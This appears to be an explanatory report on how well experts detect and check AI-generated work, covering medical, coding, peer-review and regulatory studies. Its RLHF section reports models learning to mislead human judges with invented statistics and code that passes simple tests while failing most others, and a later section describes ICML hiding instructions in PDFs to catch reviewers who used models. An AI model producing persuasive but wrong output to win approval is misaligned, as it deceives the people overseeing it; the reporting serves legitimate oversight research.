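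Machines may also make mistakes that reviewers aren't used to looking for. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of code written by people and by three AI models. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive than the human code, but it contained more high-risk security flaws and more leftover debugging code. The human code had more problems that would make it hard to maintain. A programmer who has learned to associate complicated code with danger might approve a short, tidy function that has a security flaw.

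### Doctors checking AI drafts

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages, starting from AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians failed to fix two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one fixed all four. Each faulty draft was left uncorrected by at least 13 of them, so a single obscure error can't explain the result. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

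Biro and colleagues judged the physicians by their edits, so anyone who noticed an error but left it in as harmless would count as having missed it. The study also included no human-written drafts with the same errors, so we can't tell whether the physicians would have caught more of them in a colleague's work.

Checking has worked much better for transcripts. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably because a reviewer can compare a transcript with a recording or with their own memory of the consultation, whereas a reply to a patient has no correct version to compare it with. Omissions may be particularly hard to catch even in transcripts, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

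Surveys can't fill this gap, because doctors can only report the errors they notice. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of 141 British general practitioners who used AI note-takers said they found errors in 10–30% of the notes, but the true rate could be higher.

Thorough checking also uses up the time that AI was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves, based on an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between primary care physicians and 10,105 patients.

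### When doctors know that the advice comes from a machine

Doctors often follow bad advice that they know comes from a machine, a tendency called automation bias. Labeling AI work would therefore not be enough to stop experts from accepting its mistakes.

*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. One randomly chosen group received sound advice, while the other received advice into which the researchers had inserted serious errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the first group scored 84.9% and the second 14 percentage points lower, and it attributes the difference to AI exposure. But both groups had access to AI advice, so the gap combines the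 harm from bad advice with any benefit from good advice.

One simulation suggests that AI advice can both improve and impair experts' accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites the simulation, in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable, but that figure must refer to odds unless fewer than one decision in ten was accurate to begin with.

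The largest measured effect comes from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
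|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better on these mammograms, although even the most experienced got more than half of them wrong. But years of experience made no difference to how well the 182 radiologists in the Edinburgh study detected the source. This supports the idea that training in a subject protects people against errors more than it helps them identify a source.

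Doctors may also sense that an answer is poor without being able to improve on it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave a diagnosis, saw a model's answer and tried again. When the model's answer was biased, physicians tended to rate it lower, but their second diagnoses were often no better or worse than their first. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't help. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with an odds ratio between about 6 and 5,900.

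### Wrong answers that sound right

Some machine errors may be hard to spot because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict those ratings. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This rewards answers that raters like, including those with mistakes the raters overlook.

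*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model with human feedback makes its work harder for people to judge. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

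The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. For programs, the share accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For reading questions, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one built from general user preferences. With the task-specific reward model, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

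Lack of effort doesn't explain this. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs by the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. However, training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, and the programmers also tended to write simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the programmer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find. On the reading questions, the trained model's arguments included convincing but invented statistics and consistently supported one answer, while the earlier version's arguments were sometimes contradictory.

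Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* in an ICLR blog post. They found that it cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer to 86–88% of the reading questions. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy.

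However, the newer model also avoided that problem with the shortened passages, so the cuts alone don't explain the original result. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. Their criticism makes it much less certain that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it doesn't change how the judges responded to the answers they saw. Capable readers who had three minutes accepted about two thirds of the errors that came with persuasive arguments.

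*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating. In a test about a marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

### Twice as much code

Reviewers may not have time to catch errors they are able to find. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. By April 2026, the number of pull requests per active developer was 2.09 times what it had been in early 2025, and about 90% of them were labelled as AI-authored.

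Total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on about 21%, down from about 39%. Meanwhile, the share of changes covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Even so, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take both results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

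But counting reversals leaves out many problems. Developers reverse a change only when somebody notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. They fix many bugs with a further change instead, and a security flaw can go unnoticed until someone exploits it. With fewer people reading the code, a steady share of reversals could mean that quality held up, or that it fell and fewer people noticed. The number of reversals can also grow even when their share does not. He and colleagues estimate that reversals per developer rose 1.4 times, while all changes per developer rose 1.8 times. Much of the AI code was only a few months old when the study ended, because its share rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not cover defects, incidents or the cost of maintaining the code.

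Labels at this company showed reviewers which changes came from AI. After the goal was set, AI-authored changes received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance. The label may have made reviewers more careful, or the changes may have been harder to review.

The difference is smaller in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI software. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

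Many reviewers now use AI to keep up. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their review, and interviews suggested that the growing volume of work was one reason. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 experts assessed AI-written reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. One checked an AI reviewer's claim about some code by asking another AI tool. Another wrote that a criticism seemed correct but admitted not having read all of the code.

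### Work with no answer key

Running a program shows whether it works, but no similar check shows whether a research plan is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so knowing the source would not have helped the researchers choose between them.

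In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before discussion, about what guessing would produce. After discussion, agreement was 68% for judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident, but only 49% across all judgments, so discussion by itself didn't increase agreement. Strong confidence was informative here, unlike in most of the source-detection experiments, although the 68% comes from just 65 comparisons.

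Baig and colleagues then built a test from 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with that researcher's choice 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance. The test measures agreement because the proposals have no known true ranking. Since these pairs were relatively clear cases, 77% would be too high an estimate for ordinary proposals.

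This problem also affects training. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most major RLHF papers don't report how much their raters agreed. If raters agree no more often than they would by chance, a model trained on their ratings can learn little about quality from them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof instead of relying on anyone's impression of it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line a second for eight hours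 a day would need about 590 days to read it. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), without having to settle how much of the work was Alpöge's or Claude's.

People still have to check a few things that Lean cannot. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a proof may rest on extra assumptions or contain a placeholder for a missing step. A simple command lists the assumptions. It is harder to check that the formal statement means the same as the conjecture in the title, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. An expert therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, but not the millions of lines that follow. Mathematicians can write and check such statements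 separately from any proof. For example, Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that they wrote for the shared library.

Few fields are as well prepared. In September, Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that few theorems in computer science had formal proofs, and he suspected that formal proofs would be far longer than the human versions. Length matters less if an AI writes the formal version, but someone still has to define the concepts correctly.

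A computer can check software in a similar way if someone has written down exactly what the program should do, but often nobody has. In small experiments for *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that ended one step too early. Other bugs broke rules that the code didn't state. One program divided an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days where the industry counts the actual days. AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of such bugs, depending on the model and on how obscure the rule was. Each experiment used only five functions, so the percentages mean little, but the bugs show why a reviewer may need to know the insurance business as well as the programming language.

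Experts can partly check other kinds of work. A pharmacist can compare a dose with a table, an editor can look up a citation, and another laboratory can repeat an experiment. None of these checks depends on who wrote the document, but each covers only one claim. They can't show whether a research question is worth years of work, or whether a report leaves out the most important objection.

### How far one failure predicts the other

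When reviewers have an outside standard and time to use it, being unable to tell who made the work doesn't reliably predict that they will miss its errors. Knowing the source doesn't ensure that they will catch errors either, since the doctors and radiologists who followed bad advice knew, or believed, that it came from a machine. Reviewers are more likely to fail at both tasks when they judge by overall impression, because a confident tone and a tidy structure can mislead them about both the source and the accuracy of the work. If a journal finds that its reviewers can't identify machine-written papers, it should find out how they check the results before concluding that they can't judge the science.

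Nobody seems to have used planted errors to test whether the same experts can tell both who made a work and whether it is right. Researchers could insert identical mistakes into human and AI-written reports, then ask each reviewer who wrote the report and whether it is correct. They could tell half the reviewers the true source, to see whether that helps them judge correctness. It might help reviewers who know which mistakes are typical of AI. For example, if a function were labeled as AI-written, a programmer could look for security flaws first without having to detect the source.

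## What does this mean for oversight that rests on expert review?

When experts get worse at detecting machine-generated work, it badly damages some uses of expert review and hardly affects others. Universities ask experts to confirm that a student wrote an essay, and hospitals ask them to check that a dose is right. Experts also supply the ratings that developers use to train and test AI systems, and they sign off on work so that someone is accountable for it.

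### Four uses of expert review

An institution can confirm that a person did the work only if it can detect machine-generated work or has some substitute for detection. A grade is supposed to measure what a student can do, and an excellent essay by a chatbot is no evidence of that. If examiners can't recognize such essays, grades are no longer a reliable measure of students' ability, even when every sentence in the essays is true.

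Reviewers don't usually need to know whether a machine wrote a text to catch its errors, but they can no longer rely on clumsy writing as a sign of careless work. In *The unwritten and the unread*, the copyright scholar Sag reports that only one of the 60 to 80 submissions Sag read for two academic roundtables seemed to be pure AI slop. But Sag finds it harder than before to judge what a new paper contributes, because competent-sounding prose has become so easy to produce.

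When experts rate AI answers for a developer, the developer knows where the answers came from but not whether the experts produced the ratings themselves. A tired doctor could paste the answers into a chatbot and copy its ratings, and the developer would then be paying for machine-generated ratings. This kind of oversight therefore depends on detecting machine-generated work in the reviews.

An institution can hold someone responsible for a piece of work without detecting whether a machine produced it. According to NISO (2026), the JAMA Network's medical journals hold authors responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, whether a person or an AI produced it. A signature used to be some evidence that the author had thought the work through, since nobody could write a paper without doing so. But an author can now sign a paper without reading it closely, and the journal may find out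 only after someone acts on a mistake.

### Ten thousand submissions

Suppose a journal receives 10,000 submissions and a machine wrote 500 of them. The editors allow reviewers to wrongly accuse at most 2% of honest authors, or 190 people. The number of machine-written papers the reviewers catch then depends only on their d′. Since z(0.02) is −2.05, reviewers with a d′ of 1.0 have z(H) = 1.0 − 2.05 = −1.05, so their hit rate is 14.6% and they catch 73 of the 500 papers.

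| Reviewers' d′ | Accuracy on a balanced test | Machine-made papers caught | People wrongly accused | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 95% | 437 | 190 | 70% |
| 1.0 | 69% | 73 | 190 | 28% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 20 | 190 | 10% |
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 10 | 190 | 5% |

Russell's frequent users had a d′ of about 3.2 on GPT-4o's articles, and the students who had studied histology had about 1.0 on tissue images. The urologists had about 0.3 on Gemini's abstracts.

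At this journal, reviewers with a d′ of 1.0 would miss 427 machine-made papers, and nearly three quarters of their accusations would be false, although a d′ of 1.0 would look respectable in a published experiment. They would catch only 63 more machine-made papers than they would by guessing, while the best reviewers would catch 427 more. About 85% of the benefit is therefore lost while the reviewers' ability is still well above chance.

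Telling reviewers to be more careful doesn't solve this. If the editors want 90% of accusations to be right, reviewers with a d′ of 3.2 can meet that target while catching about 355 machine-made papers and wrongly accusing about 40 people. Reviewers with a d′ of 1.0 would have to be so strict that they caught fewer than one in 100,000 machine-made papers, if the bell curves remain accurate that far into the tails.

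A weak suspicion can still help editors decide whom to ask for notes. With a d′ of 1.0, the reviewers flag 263 papers, of which 73 are machine-made. In a random selection of 263 papers, the editors would expect only 13. Asking all 263 authors for their notes may be reasonable, but only if the request does them no harm, because 190 of them have done nothing wrong.

### Watermarks, drafts and interviews

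Those notes are a provenance record, or evidence of how someone made the work. Some provenance records are automatic. A model can watermark text by slightly favoring certain words according to a secret key, and a program with the key can check whether those words appear too often. A camera or image generator can attach digitally signed metadata that records where the file came from.

Provenance metadata and watermarks don't depend on expert judgment, and both can have very low false-alarm rates. But a screenshot removes metadata, and rewriting a text with another model weakens its watermark. People who run open-weight models on their own computers can often leave out both.

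If marks survived in 200 of the journal's 500 machine-made papers, the editors would catch far more of these papers than reviewers with a d′ of 1.0, with almost no false accusations. The other 300 would be among 9,800 unmarked papers, so the chance that a paper is machine-made would fall only from 5% overall to 3% for those without a mark. A missing mark would therefore be weak evidence that a person wrote the paper.

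In Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026), computer scientist Jinjin Gu recommends checking where a scientific image came from instead of relying on a detector. AI may have sharpened a real photograph or added one small object to it, so there may be no clear answer to whether the whole image is AI-generated. Publication also compresses images, which destroys fine detail that might have shown whether AI was used. A journal could ask for the microscope's original files, although a forger might supply fake ones.

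Li (2026), in *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI, tricking even academic journals*, suggests that scientists should document images as carefully as they document data, stating whether each image is an observation, a simulation or an illustration, and how they verified it. The New England Journal of Medicine retracted a paper in April 2026 after discovering that someone had manipulated a clinical image with AI.

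Drafts and timestamps helped to clear the accused winners of the Commonwealth and Caine prizes. But the Commonwealth Foundation took a month to check five stories, so a journal could check only a few papers this way. A cheat can also fake this evidence by asking a model for rough drafts and retyping them over a week, and an honest author who dictates may have little to show. Authors could keep records as they work. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (Loi, 2025) describes tracking AI assistance, which is easier than reconstructing it after an accusation.

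Examiners can also interview authors. At 20 minutes each, interviewing all 10,000 of the journal's authors would take more than 3,300 hours, but interviewing only the 263 whose papers the reviewers flagged would take about 88. An interview can test whether authors understand the work but can't establish whether they wrote it, because someone can study a chatbot's paper the night before, and a nervous author may explain her own work badly. For a university, understanding may matter most anyway.

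### Software, panels and planted tests

For ordinary prose, software detectors are the obvious substitute for expert reviewers. If a detector kept the 97% hit rate and 0.01% false-alarm rate that Desai and colleagues measured, it would catch 485 of the 500 papers and lead to about one false accusation. It would do much worse on mathematics and on text from models fine-tuned to imitate an author. The image investigator Elisabeth Bik told Times Higher Education that the two tools she uses are good at finding reused pictures but "have trouble" with AI-generated ones.

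The journal could also put several reviewers on each paper. If k reviewers with the same d′ average their suspicions, the panel's sensitivity is

panel d′ = d′ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between their impressions of papers from the same source. Five independent reviewers with a d′ of 1.0 would have a joint d′ of 2.24 and catch about 286 papers. With a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible for people who learned the same clues, d′ would be only 1.29 and they would catch about 111. At the $2.80 per reading that Russell and colleagues paid for short articles, five readings of every submission would cost $140,000, and full papers would cost more.

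All of these calculations assume that the journal knows its reviewers' d′, which it almost certainly doesn't. Some airports test their luggage screeners with software that inserts images of weapons into real scans and records whether the screener notices. A journal could likewise plant papers of known origin, some by current models and some by people, among its ordinary submissions. This would show what reviewers notice when nobody has told them to look for machine-generated work.

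Measuring how well one reviewer can distinguish machine-made papers from human ones would take many papers. If a reviewer with a true d′ of 1.0 judged 20 of each, the margin of error would be about ±0.8, too wide to tell 1.0 from 0.3. If 50 reviewers each judged four of each, the margin for the group would be about ±0.3, or somewhat wider because each reviewer's answers are related to one another.

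The journal would therefore learn how its reviewers perform as a group, but this would take 400 extra reviews. Unpaid reviewers might resent this unless they had agreed to it. The planted papers would also have to be as well disguised as the machine-generated papers people actually submit, and the measurement would go out of date when new models appeared.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act includes rules on both human oversight and labeling. Article 14 covers oversight of high-risk systems, including some used in hiring, education and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing such a system must be able to notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

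Under the law, overseers need to recognize bad output, but they don't need to detect its source because they know it comes from an AI. The law also says that systems must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough, since even physicians trained in AI did worse with bad advice than with sound advice. For remote biometric identification, the law generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities can be exempt.

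*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) raises the problem of defining when oversight is effective. A regulator could measure effectiveness by inserting wrong outputs into an overseer's normal work and recording how many of them the overseer stops and how many correct outputs the overseer rejects.

Article 14 was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

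Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it, although systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply. Source code and standard editing are exempt, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies can follow a voluntary code, described in the Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission's draft guidelines don't require the marks to be visible to people, according to IP Stars, so a reviewer who doesn't run a detection tool may not notice that a paper is marked.

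Organizations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also label it visibly. They don't have to label text that has had human review or editorial control, as long as somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission gives academic peer review as an example of human review, and says that a spelling check doesn't count. A journal could therefore publish an AI-written paper without a label once reviewers had examined its substance. Readers would then rely on the reviewers to judge whether the content is sound, and might not know that AI wrote it.

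### What journals and conferences ask

Most of the recent journal policies rely on authors to disclose their AI use. The American Journal of Political Science requires them to report any AI tool they used in the research or the manuscript and describe the tasks (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026, *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*). The American Physical Society used to allow only light editing with AI. In June 2026 it replaced that limit with a broader policy, under which it asks for details such as how authors verified the results, Knowledgespeak reports. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rejects papers without review if their authors used AI extensively and didn't disclose it.

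Few authors seem to comply with such rules. When nobody can check disclosures, the rules mainly inconvenience honest authors. *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* (Blake, 2026) cites an analysis of 75,172 papers published since 2023, of which only about 0.1%, or about 75 papers, explicitly disclosed AI use. Nature reported that about 14% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 contained words typical of AI models. The two figures cover different papers, and some of the AI use may not have required disclosure, but the gap is very large.

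钟 (2026) reports in *多家期刊拒绝人工智能参与撰写稿件，润色也不行* that several Chinese journals have banned AI writing, even for polishing. One of them, the youth studies journal *Qingnian Xuebao*, concedes that it can't fully screen submissions, or even its published articles, for AI involvement, and it holds authors responsible for any violation.

Even when reviewers suspect AI, editors may not act. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, reports receiving three largely AI-generated papers to review in two months. All three journals required disclosure of AI use, and Munger considered it missing or incomplete each time. The editors said they would do nothing about it, though Munger could mention the concern in a critical review. Munger's only evidence is a claim to be able to tell, which may well be true, but an editor who doesn't know a reviewer's false-alarm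 rate has good reason to hesitate.

The most effective enforcement so far used hidden instructions rather than anyone's judgment of style. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, let reviewers for its 2026 meeting choose between a policy that banned AI and one that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The organizers hid instructions in the papers' PDF files that people couldn't see but a model would read, so they could recognize reviews written with a model.

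ICML caught 506 reviewers breaking its rules on AI use, including 51 who had used AI for more than half of their reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (ICML, 2026) reports that the conference then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. These papers belonged to 398 of the reviewers, who had explicitly agreed to the rules they broke. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows such rejections "regardless of the merit of the submission".

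A hidden instruction works no matter how human the model's prose sounds. But it catches only people who give the model the original file, and reviewers who know about it can remove it.

### Should the source matter if the work is sound?

ICML rejected those papers because reviewers had broken a promise, which is different from claiming that AI makes a review worthless. People who want to detect AI writing are often concerned with this kind of honesty. Anna Wexler, a journal editor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Marketplace (*AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself*, 2026) that it was "disheartening" to see colleagues submit articles written with AI. The editors of *Qingnian Xuebao* argue that an idea can't be separated from its wording, so an article written partly by AI doesn't fully show the author's original thinking.

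H. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of Science, wrote in July 2026 that AI was making scientific publishing slower, worse and more expensive, partly because editors had to deal with invented references and other mistakes. Writing a paper used to take months, which limited how many poor ones reviewers had to read. If an author can produce a paper in an afternoon, reviewers may run out of time even if they judge each paper fairly.

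虎嗅网's *AI在科学出版中并非更慢更差更贵* (2026), a reply by an ecologist at Fudan University, blames the pressure on academics to publish and treats AI's current faults as temporary. It also argues that detection is hopeless, because OpenAI shut down its text detector in 2023. That evidence is out of date, since software now recognizes ordinary AI prose very well.

The philosopher Peter Singer, who co-edits the Journal of Controversial Ideas, goes further in *why reject the best?*, an essay reposted by Your Democracy. He thinks journals exist to advance knowledge and should publish an AI-written paper if it is good enough. Contributors would state whether they were the author, a co-author with AI, the prompt writer, or merely an agent who submitted the article and dealt with the editors.

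In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* tried to start a debate by knowingly publishing an article written mostly by Anthropic's Claude, according to *Philosophically speaking* (Linacre, 2026). The philosopher Simon Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" working with a doctoral student.

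Singer's proposal still depends on source detection, because editors would use Pangram to check what contributors said about their roles. Singer accepts that this will work only as long as the best detector stays ahead of the best tools for disguising AI text. *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?* (Weinberg, 2026) discusses Kyle van Oosterum's "simple principle", which lets writers ask an AI for any help they could properly ask of a person, such as checking facts, but forbids them to take credit for an article the AI wrote. This principle has a similar weakness, because readers still have to trust the writer about who did what.

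The disagreement is easier to resolve if we consider each institution's purpose. A journal that wants true results can judge a proof on its merits, and would lose a valid result by rejecting a correct one, but a university has to consider the source because it is grading the student's own ability. Journals can also limit the number of papers they receive by capping how many each person may submit, which doesn't require detecting machine-generated work. They would have to verify identities, though, and some authors would recruit friends to submit for them.

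### When experts judge AI systems

Developers often measure a model by how closely its answers match those of experts. If some experts secretly use AI, the model will look better than it is. Suppose a model agrees with doctors' own judgment on 60% of cases, but the doctors copied 30% of their answers from the same model. Measured agreement will be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 100%, or 72%. Developers can prevent this by having experts work under supervision, which costs more and may limit who takes part.

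One benefit of weaker source detection is that blind comparisons work better. In these comparisons, experts rate answers without being told whether a person or a model wrote them, so that their opinion of AI doesn't affect the ratings. This fails if they can tell anyway. The retina specialists in the Brazilian study identified the source 83% of the time, so their quality ratings may partly reflect what they think of chatbots. Researchers could ask raters to guess the source after rating each answer, then report d′ alongside the ratings. A d′ near zero would show that the blinding had worked.

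Expert approval wouldn't show that the answers were right, because experts can miss errors. Developers can estimate how many they miss by planting known errors among the answers. If experts catch 40% of the planted errors and find real errors in 6% of the other answers, the true error rate in those answers is probably about 15%, assuming the real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

That assumption will often be wrong, because people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Even specialists disagree about which of two research proposals is better, so for work like this it may be impossible to plant an error that everyone would accept as an error.
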